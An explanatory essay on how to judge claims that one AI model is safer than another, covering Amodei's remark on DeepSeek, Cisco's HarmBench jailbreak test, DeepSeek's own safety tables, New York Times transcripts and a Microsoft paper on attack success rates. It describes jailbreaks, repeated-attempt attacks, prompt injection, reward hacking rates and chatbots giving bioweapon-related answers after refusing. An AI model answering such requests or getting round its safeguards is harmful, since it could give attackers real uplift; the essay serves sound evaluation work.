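# Judging claims that one AI developer's model is safer than another's when no numbers are given

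## What a claim that one AI model is safer can mean

Companies that build AI models, government institutes that test them and independent evaluators often claim publicly that one company's model is safer than another's, or harder to misuse. Some publish their results with the claim, while others give only a ranking. In 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the worst Anthropic had tested. An outsider cannot check such a claim without the test questions, the scores and the list of models compared. Before checking it, a reader also has to work out what the speaker means by "safer", because the word can refer to at least four quantities, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

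### Capability, willingness, resistance and expected harm

*Capability* is what a model can do when its users try hard and nothing stops it. By this measure, the safer model is the one that can do less. Testers set hard questions or tasks, preferably for a version of the model without safeguards. They also work on *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's full capability. Poor elicitation produces a low score that is falsely reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI used versions without the public models' guardrails against cyberattacks and still presented the results as a minimum.

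A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model that crosses one is more capable of causing harm than its weaker rivals, but it may also be better protected because the policy requires those safeguards.

Willingness is how readily a model answers harmful requests made in plain words. Testers report the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests the model answers, or the *refusal rate*, the share it refuses. A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so a careful tester also counts *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) on national security and public safety, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score. Its harmful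 prompts are adversarial and written by experts, so the risk score combines plain willingness with some resistance to attack. Scale AI also points out that well-known tests of dangerous knowledge, including one in virology, measure capability but not safeguards.

A claim that one model is safer can mean that its safeguards better resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a grader judges that the attacker got the forbidden output. Counting attempts and counting goals can give very different figures for the same model. The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On a test of safeguards against biological misuse, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2%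 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Developers report these quantities separately in their own documents. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on the model's answers to challenging prompts, on jailbreaks, and, under the title "Preparedness", on capabilities. A spokesman who summarized all this as "our safest model" would omit the distinction that his own company's document makes.

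Most listeners probably take "safer" to mean less expected harm in the world, which no test measures directly. Estimating that harm requires a *threat model*, which states who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. It also requires a figure for *uplift*, how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. Both are hard to get in biology. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the think-tank RAND, says getting information from a model is only a small part of the process, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. As she told the Financial Times in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, nobody can test the whole process experimentally, because that would mean letting a test subject build a bioweapon. Transformer's *How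 worried should we be about AI biorisk?* traces much of the disagreement among experts to the lack of any real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

A high capability score doesn't directly show how much harm a model could enable. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models scored 55% to 61% on a virology troubleshooting test where leading experts averaged 22%. It also describes a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, published in February 2026, in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet. The trial shows why harm can't be inferred from a test score alone, but it had too few successes to rule out a real benefit from AI, and newer models may do better. Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks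 and Real-World Risk*, is a review mainly about this gap between test results and estimates of real-world risk.

### What stands between a user and the model

Three of the four quantities depend on safeguards, which are of two kinds. *Model-level safeguards* are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. *System-level safeguards* are protections around the model, namely classifiers (smaller programs that look for dangerous content and block the request or the answer) and monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns. Some systems also redirect requests. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which The Irish Times says the company considers safer in those fields. Someone who asks Fable biology questions and counts the refusals is therefore mostly testing Opus 4.8.

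One model name can therefore cover several configurations that behave very differently. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations may use, has the same weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did no further training or tuning, and changed only the limit on what the model answers and who has access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. With no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra's extra refusals are enough to account for that gap, so it is not evidence that GPT-Rosalind-6 knows more biology. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct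 answer, in case safety training conceals knowledge, and GPT-Rosalind-6 reaches 85.0% on that measure.

Testers sometimes get access to configurations that the public never sees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models for biological risk, received several variants of a single version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. As SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes, one had the biological classifiers switched off, one had neither model-level nor system-level biological safeguards, and others had the full protection of the public product. On a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the variants with full protection refused every request. The first variant without classifiers refused 2.1%. Both are true refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra". (OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers.)

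Whether one model is safer than another can also depend on when they are tested. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an *open-weight model*. The developer can't impose system-level safeguards on a copy that runs on someone else's computer, and the user can remove the model-level ones. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from such models was trivial and cheap, and that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading closed ones. The risk from a determined attacker therefore depends heavily on an open-weight model's capability and very little on its refusal rate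 as released. The default behaviour still matters to an ordinary business that hosts the model itself and doesn't want to tamper with it, as Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter points out in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### An invented example

Alder and Birch are invented models. Alder's developer has trained it thoroughly to refuse harmful requests and sells it only to vetted laboratories, but has not added a classifier. Birch is less capable, and anyone can use it. Its refusal training is lax on borderline topics, but a good classifier blocks requests on the most serious ones.

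| Quantity | Alder | Birch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: virology questions answered correctly, safeguards off | 60% | 40% | Birch |
| Willingness: share of 200 plain harmful requests answered | 2% | 10% | Alder |
| Resistance: share of 100 gravely harmful goals reached by jailbreak | 40% | 5% | Birch |
| Expected harm: additional attacks per year | 1.2 in a million | 5 in a million | Alder |

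The last row is the product of three numbers: how many people with bad intentions try the model in a year, the chance that each gets the help (here, the attack success rate), and the added chance that the help leads to an attack. Suppose one such person gets through Alder's vetting, and Alder's help adds 3 chances in a million. The result is 1 × 0.40 × 3, or 1.2 in a million. Suppose a hundred such people try Birch, whose poorer help adds 1 chance in a million. The result is 100 × 0.05 × 1, or 5 in a million.

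Each maker could truthfully say that its model is safer and cite two measurements in support. The order in the last row could also reverse without any change to Alder itself. If Alder's maker opened it to the public and the same hundred people tried it, the result would be 100 × 0.40 × 3, or 120 in a million, which is 24 times Birch's figure.

### What a bare ranking leaves out

If an honest speaker says which quantity a ranking concerns but gives no scores, the ranking tells us that the named model did worse than the others listed on that speaker's test, in the configuration the speaker used. This is some evidence, and it is stronger if the tester has a good record. But it doesn't show how well any model did in absolute terms, since all of the models could be good, or even the top-ranked one could be easy to break.

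A claim that one model is safer also doesn't show how large the gap is. The research nonprofit FAR.AI searched four leading models for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost there above $14,200. A ranking without figures would put Gemini one place above Grok and one place below the two leaders, even though an attack on Gemini cost about five times as much to find as one on Grok, and an attack on either leader would cost at least fifty times as much to find as one on Gemini. The leaders' result is also relative to the search, which drew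 on publicly documented techniques.

The number of models compared also matters. Ranking last of four is different from ranking last of the 54 models on Gray Swan's biological test, and a speaker who doesn't list the models may have compared a rival's old or small one with their own best. Naming only the company isn't enough, because one company's models can differ widely. Gray Swan's figures for *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete a task, include 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and, as iAfrica reports, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

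A ranking also leaves out uncertainty. If one model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests and another answers 8, the first ranks as safer, but the difference could easily come from the choice of requests. Test settings can change a score by a similar amount. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on one SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original run had used web search, while the comparison models' runs had not. The 2.4-point correction is nearly as large as the roughly three-point gap SecureBio reports between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its virology test.

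Models can rank differently on different safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate in Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%, but Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Someone told only that a tracker ranked a model safest can't tell which of these results the speaker means.

Testers have a good reason to withhold some detail. Gray Swan uses a *private benchmark*, a test whose makers don't publish the questions, to keep its questions out of the data developers use to train new models. In biology, the questions might also help an attacker. But Gray Swan still publishes a score for each model and a description of its method, so the need to protect the questions doesn't by itself explain a missing score.

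Some rankings grade companies rather than models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. The indicators range from whistleblowing policies to lobbying, and only a few are test scores of a model. Anthropic's C+, the highest grade, is therefore a judgement of the company's conduct and openness. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

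## Anthropic's claim in 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst it had tested

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, reportedly at a fraction of their cost. Within weeks, Amodei discussed it with Jordan Schneider on the podcast ChinaTalk. Most of the interview is about American export controls on AI chips, but near the end Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek.

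Amodei called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously. He said Anthropic had run its national security evaluations on DeepSeek's models. These evaluations test whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", because there were "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to keep it from giving out such information.

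He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

### What the remark left out

Amodei gave no figures, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published any for this test since. An outsider who wanted to check the remark would lack at least the following:

- The model version. Amodei spoke of "the DeepSeek models" and then of "the DeepSeek model". Earlier in the interview he had discussed both R1 and V3, the model underneath it.
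- The set-up. Anthropic could have used DeepSeek's own online service, which may filter answers, or a downloaded copy, which doesn't.
- The number of questions, and whether they asked openly for help with a weapon or looked like ordinary laboratory queries.
- The rivals. "Basically any model we'd ever tested" doesn't name one.
- The scores, for DeepSeek or anyone else.
- Whether the testers used jailbreaks. A model that answers plain requests is in a worse state than one that answers only under attack.
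- The grading: who judged the answers, and whether they checked them for accuracy or only for the absence of a refusal.

### Two claims in one sentence

The remark combines a claim about capability (the model produced hard-to-find information) with a claim about willingness (nothing stopped it from doing so), and the two claims need different evidence.

Specialists would have to check that the answers were correct to support the claim about capability, since a fluent answer about virology can be wrong at a critical step. Anthropic would also need a baseline, such as evidence that people with a search engine and textbooks mostly fail the same questions. To rank DeepSeek's model against others on capability, Anthropic would have to test the others with their safeguards off.

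Testers can check the claim about willingness by counting the requests each model refused, without judging the biology. A single refusal would disprove "absolutely no blocks," but how strongly the tests support it depends on the number of requests. No refusals in ten requests is much weaker evidence than no refusals in a thousand.

Amodei's wording suggests that he was ranking models by their willingness to give dangerous information. He said that the model did worst "in that" it had no blocks, and ChinaTalk's list of the episode's topics includes DeepSeek's "willingness to generate information about bioweapons". This reading also explains how the model could be the worst and still not dangerous, since a model can answer every question and still lack the information needed to help anyone. A researcher who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that testing teams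 had cleared the earlier leading models because they were too weak to be used for extreme harm, but that developers could no longer count on such weakness.

A model's failure to refuse unsafe requests therefore matters more as models improve. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an academic safety assessment of R1 and similar models, likewise concluded that the better a model reasons, the more harm its answers to unsafe questions could do.

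### How far to trust it

Amodei had reasons to speak badly of DeepSeek. In the same interview, he described the company as a new competitor and argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, including the H20, which existing controls still allowed. He also mentioned that Anthropic had that day released something that made models much harder to jailbreak, and a rival with no blocks at all made Anthropic look better by comparison.

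These interests are a reason for caution, but the transcript gives little sign that they led Amodei to make the remark. He didn't use the test to argue for export controls. He argued that a lead of up to two years over China would give American companies time to make their own models safe. That argument depended on how powerful Chinese models were, not on how readily they answered questions about weapons. He offered the test result as advice to DeepSeek and then said that the models weren't dangerous. Someone trying to frighten listeners into supporting export controls would probably have left that out.

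There are also reasons to believe Anthropic's CEO. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025), Anthropic ran the test routinely on AI models, so it had earlier results for comparison. Few others had such specialist tests, and the questions may well be unsafe to publish.

Later tests, including the US government's, were consistent with Anthropic's claim. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested, including biology. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. The security company Enkrypt AI found that R1 could be manipulated into helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Enkrypt AI's main result was that R1 was 11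 times more likely than a competing model to generate harmful output. Such a ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates, because 11 times could mean 5.5% against 0.5% or 88% against 8%.

Most of this later evidence concerns jailbreaks, other subjects or newer models. It makes Amodei's claim about missing blocks easier to believe, but not his claim about rare information, for which his word is still the only evidence.

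### Cisco's test of the same weeks

Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, published a test of R1 on January 31, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It gave far more detail than Amodei did. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. The sample covered six of the benchmark's seven categories. For each prompt, the researchers ran a program that searches automatically for a jailbreak. They reported the attack success rate as a share of prompts, not of attempts. They set the models to "temperature 0", which removes most of the randomness from their answers and makes the results easier to reproduce. Software detected refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

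The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts on R1. Cisco's article shows the other models' results in a chart. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* lists them as 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

Press reports disagree about the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro reports 26%, Capacity reports 36%, and SecurityWeek puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. The 36% figure is almost certainly right, because ITPro also reports that Claude's rate was 87.5% on cybercrime prompts and averaged about 26% across the other categories, which would make the overall rate higher than 26%.

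The test used 50 prompts, so each one is worth two percentage points. R1 failed on all 50, Llama on 48 and GPT-4o on 43. R1's 100% failure rate made the headlines, but it failed on only two more prompts than Llama, and another random draw of prompts could easily have closed that gap. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, which failed on 13, is much too large to explain by the choice of prompts.

Cisco's test provides even less evidence about biology. Its fifty prompts covered six categories, or about eight prompts each, and R1, Llama and GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly on the chemical and biological ones. Since R1 failed on every prompt in the test, all three models would have failed on every prompt in that category. DeepSeek's model was therefore apparently no worse than two leading American models on the part of the test closest to Amodei's subject. The test also counted any jailbroken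 answer as a successful attack, even if a search engine could have found everything in it.

Cisco had its own interest, because it sells a product that tests and protects AI models, and its article recommends that businesses buy protection from third parties. The article also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have made the model less safe, but ITPro points out that there was no direct evidence for this. Two Cisco researchers, Conley and Chang, have since warned against relying on a single figure of this kind. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), they found that testing single prompts and longer conversations together ranked leading models in a different order than testing either alone.

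### How the two tests became one story

News reports put Amodei's remark and Cisco's percentages side by side. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, introduces DeepSeek in its first sentence as the company behind R1. Amodei hadn't said which model Anthropic tested, but a reader would naturally assume it was R1, the model Cisco had tested. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Raises Bioweapons Safety Concerns in Anthropic Testing* reports the remark, mentions growing scrutiny of DeepSeek's safety, and then immediately describes what Cisco had done the week before.

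A reader of such a story sees "the worst" on bioweapons and, a few lines later, a failure rate of 100%. That rate comes from Cisco's test of jailbreaks on a mixture of topics, and Anthropic has not published a number for its own test. Readers can easily mistake Cisco's figure for Anthropic's score. At least one person in an online discussion quoted Cisco's percentages as Anthropic's bioweapons results until another commenter pointed out the mistake. The combined story seems stronger than either source because it joins Anthropic's alarming subject to Cisco's precise number.

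### DeepSeek's own assessment

Later in 2025, DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 as a supplement to its *Nature* paper on the model. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, oversaw the paper. The assessment gives most of the details Amodei omitted, including the model versions, the rival models, the scores and the grading method.

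*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the "risk control system" on DeepSeek's own service. Software compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek's V3 model with a set of safety rules, and V3 judges whether the service should withdraw the answer. DeepSeek tested its models both with this system and without it, which is how a downloaded copy would run.

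The company's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions in total. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample. For a second test, the researchers combined the questions with jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232.

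| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
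| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

These results depend heavily on two of the details that Amodei left out, the model's version and its set-up. Under jailbreaks, R1 alone gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3 alone. The set-up made an even bigger difference. With risk control, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than Claude or o1, although it did so by refusing almost everything. Without risk control, it was by far the worst model in the table. The same study could therefore be used to support a claim that DeepSeek's service was safer than Claude or a claim that R1 was the least safe model tested.

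DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used. R1 alone gave a safe response to 35.0% of the prompts and R1 with risk control to 89.3%, whereas Cisco's figures imply 0%. Tests that use the same benchmark can differ. The original HarmBench wraps its requests in 16 methods of attack, while a Stanford leaderboard sends them directly and uses a different grader, according to AIMS's *HarmBench*. DeepSeek replaced the original grader with GPT-4o because it found the original unreliable, and Cisco ran its own jailbreak search.

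In its paper, DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, since R1 readily supplied song lyrics on request. The reasoning that R1 displays before its answer also lowered the score. When DeepSeek hid this reasoning from the grader, the score of R1 alone rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. That fits *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, which found that R1's reasoning was a greater safety concern than its final answers.

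Amodei's claim that R1 had "absolutely no blocks" could hold for his questions but not for DeepSeek's. Over DeepSeek's whole set of plain questions, R1 alone refused 5.6% and gave safe answers to about 69%, so it did have some safeguards. But DeepSeek reports no separate result for biology, and the nearest category, illegal and criminal behaviour, ranges from terrorism to gambling and animal abuse. R1 may have refused crude requests for help with violence and still answered technical questions about pathogens, which can look like ordinary science.

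DeepSeek chose the questions and assessed its own product, so the favourable results are somewhat suspect. For instance, DeepSeek says that R1 handles illegal requests exceptionally well, but that is true only with risk control, which reduces unsafe answers in that category to 6.6%. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers were unsafe, making this its second-worst category. The unfavourable results are easier to trust, because DeepSeek had nothing to gain by inventing them. They are the best published support for the view that R1 was unusually easy to misuse once downloaded.

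### Transcripts given to the New York Times

In April 2026, biosecurity experts offered a different kind of evidence by sharing chatbots' actual answers. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the paper. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied troubling answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist, who requested anonymity, had asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He found its 8,000-word answer partly inaccurate but thought it could still have helped someone with malicious intent.

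Other people can examine a transcript. The New York Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and one of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations weren't detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Both sides could read the text they were arguing about, whereas people outside Anthropic had no such evidence from Amodei's test to examine.

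A transcript proves that a chatbot can give a certain answer, but not how often it does. Suppose a chatbot answers a dangerous question in 1% of attempts, independently each time. Someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one answer. A chatbot that answers half the time would produce a similar transcript after a try or two. A reader needs the number of attempts to distinguish the two chatbots, and the article doesn't give it. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and it isn't clear how many of his approaches failed.

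The published examples can't support a ranking either, because they involve different questions to different chatbots. Google's chatbot might have refused what ChatGPT answered, or the reverse. (The article does include one ranking, from a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. It names neither the report nor any figures.)

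The conversations show that a model with blocks can still fail to withhold information. ChatGPT told Esvelt that it wouldn't model the spread of biological material through the air, and then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. A tester who had stopped at the first reply would have recorded a refusal. When reporters asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, it refused and suggested switching to an older version, which discussed the subject in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic had deliberately designed the switch, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic had the blocks that Amodei found missing at DeepSeek, and people still got answers that worried experts.

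An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its launch. The chatbot described how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the company, so the public doesn't know which model he tested. Amodei named DeepSeek as the developer but didn't describe any of its model's answers.

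### A version that others could have checked

Amodei could have kept every question secret and still made his remark checkable. Another laboratory with biology questions of its own could have run the same version in the same way, counted the refusals and compared the result with his. For that it would have needed the version, the set-up, the number of requests, the rivals and separate scores for refusals and for correct answers. With letters in place of the figures that only Anthropic has, this would have been enough:

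> We asked a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 and the public versions of models A, B and C N plainly worded questions about bioweapons, without jailbreaks. R1 refused none, and the others refused X, Y and Z. Biologists judged P of R1's answers both correct and hard to find online, compared with Q, R and S for the other models with their safeguards off.

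## When two attack success rates can be compared

Figures make a claim easier to check, but two published figures may still measure different things. Most public comparisons of safeguards use attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. All of them work at Microsoft, most at Microsoft Research. They take their method from statistics and the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as the health of an economy.

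### The rate and the quantity it estimates

The paper begins with an invented clinical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity to be estimated the *estimand*. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

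An attack success rate is also an estimate. A tester tries a particular set of harmful prompts and counts the successes, but a buyer or regulator wants to know how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed in general. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability with a threat model, in a narrower sense than the usual account of who might cause harm and how. It has three parts:

- The success criterion is a rule that says, for any prompt and answer, whether the answer is one the model shouldn't have given. It is an ideal, like the verdict of an expert who never makes a mistake. The grader in a real test, usually another AI model, only approximates it.
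- The distribution of goals says which harmful requests the attackers make and how often. The test prompts should be a sample from it.
- The conditions cover what the attackers have to work with, such as their method, their information and their access to the model.

A tester who tries each goal more than once also needs a rule for combining the results. With one attempt per goal, the tester is estimating α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], where P is a prompt drawn from the distribution of goals, R is the model's response, and s is the success criterion, which equals 1 when the response is undesirable.

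The paper then sets two requirements, and a comparison that meets both is meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands would support the claim if we knew both exactly. *Measurement validity* means that each published rate accurately measures its own estimand.

Running the same test on both models doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing for both, because one developer may have trained its model on the test's prompts. Measuring the same thing can also require different prompts, as when a tester compares how a system behaves in English and in French.

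### One attempt against many

The paper's main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They took one final answer to each prompt for the established method, but for their own they collected 392 answers to each prompt, had a program pick the most promising, and counted a success if that answer passed. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

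The same problem can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose Model A always answers the same 10% of harmful prompts and never answers the rest, while Model B answers every prompt with probability 5%, independently each time. With one attempt per prompt, A looks worse, at 10% against B's 5%. By the third attempt, B looks worse, at 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. After 50 attempts, A is still at 10% and B is at 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

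If prompt *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, the expected rate over K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ across the prompts. The rate for one attempt is the average of the pᵢ, so it doesn't show how they are spread, which is the only difference between A and B.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. The one-attempt rate suits a casual user, or a service that closes accounts after a suspicious request. The rate over 50 attempts suits a persistent attacker whom nobody stops, which usually describes someone running a downloaded model. The pattern of failures also matters to the developer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that developers can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that change from run to run. By that standard A is easier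 to repair, although an attacker whose goal falls within A's 10% succeeds on the first attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on real models. They gave two sizes of Llama 2 Chat the 100 harmful prompts that Huang and colleagues had used. They collected 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. On the larger model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

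The results for individual prompts explain the difference. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt average, but not over many attempts, because small chances add up. Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings made models more vulnerable. In the new experiment, this was largely true only when the attacker got many attempts.

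Sophisticated attacks also look better than they are when they get more attempts than the baseline. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per prompt, but tried the plain prompts, their baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain prompts succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova's team put the same 160 plain prompts to that model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the extra attempts. The remaining five-point difference is weak evidence that the jailbreak works better, because the two teams used different graders.

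These experiments used models from 2023, and the paper picks well-known examples rather than counting how many published comparisons fail. Newer models with better safeguards may give very different rates, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies to them if their answers vary.

Testing every prompt hundreds of times is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own probability of success and uses a few attempts per prompt to estimate the attack success rate over many attempts. This could make two tests with different numbers of attempts comparable, but the estimate depends on assumptions about prompts that rarely succeed. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten attempts usually can't distinguish it from one that never works.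 Over a thousand attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Even the one-attempt rate is somewhat unstable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that asking once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and ten for a deployment decision. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs even with fixed prompts and no random choice of words, though the changes almost cancelled out in the totals.

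Attack success rates can also differ in ways the name doesn't show. Some testers look for universal attacks, as FAR.AI did, while others allow a different attack for each goal, which makes success easier. Some test an attack on the prompts they used to develop it, and others test it on new prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found two papers that use "Top-1" for different calculations. They also found that many studies define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers often can't tell whether two rates are comparable.

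### Whether the prompts are harmful

An attack success rate can be invalid because some of the prompts aren't harmful. In Chu and colleagues' study, plain prompts in some categories, including adult content, succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. One of these prompts, classed as harmful, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A reasonable reader of the providers' policies would not object to a model answering it.

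The category of political activities had a similar fault. Chu and colleagues reported that a jailbreak succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, even though OpenAI prohibited such use. Chouldechova's team compared the category's ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, so even the reply "yes, what would you like?" might count as a successful jailbreak.

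Prompts like these can distort a ranking even when every model receives the same set. A model that is strict about dating advice and lax about pathogens could look safer than one that is the reverse, because the test has more questions about dating.

Comparing one model's rates across subjects is even riskier, since nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. The paper likens it to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison would make sense if the prompts reflected the harmful requests that real users make in each subject, because it would then show where the deployed model misbehaves most often.

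### What a confidence interval covers

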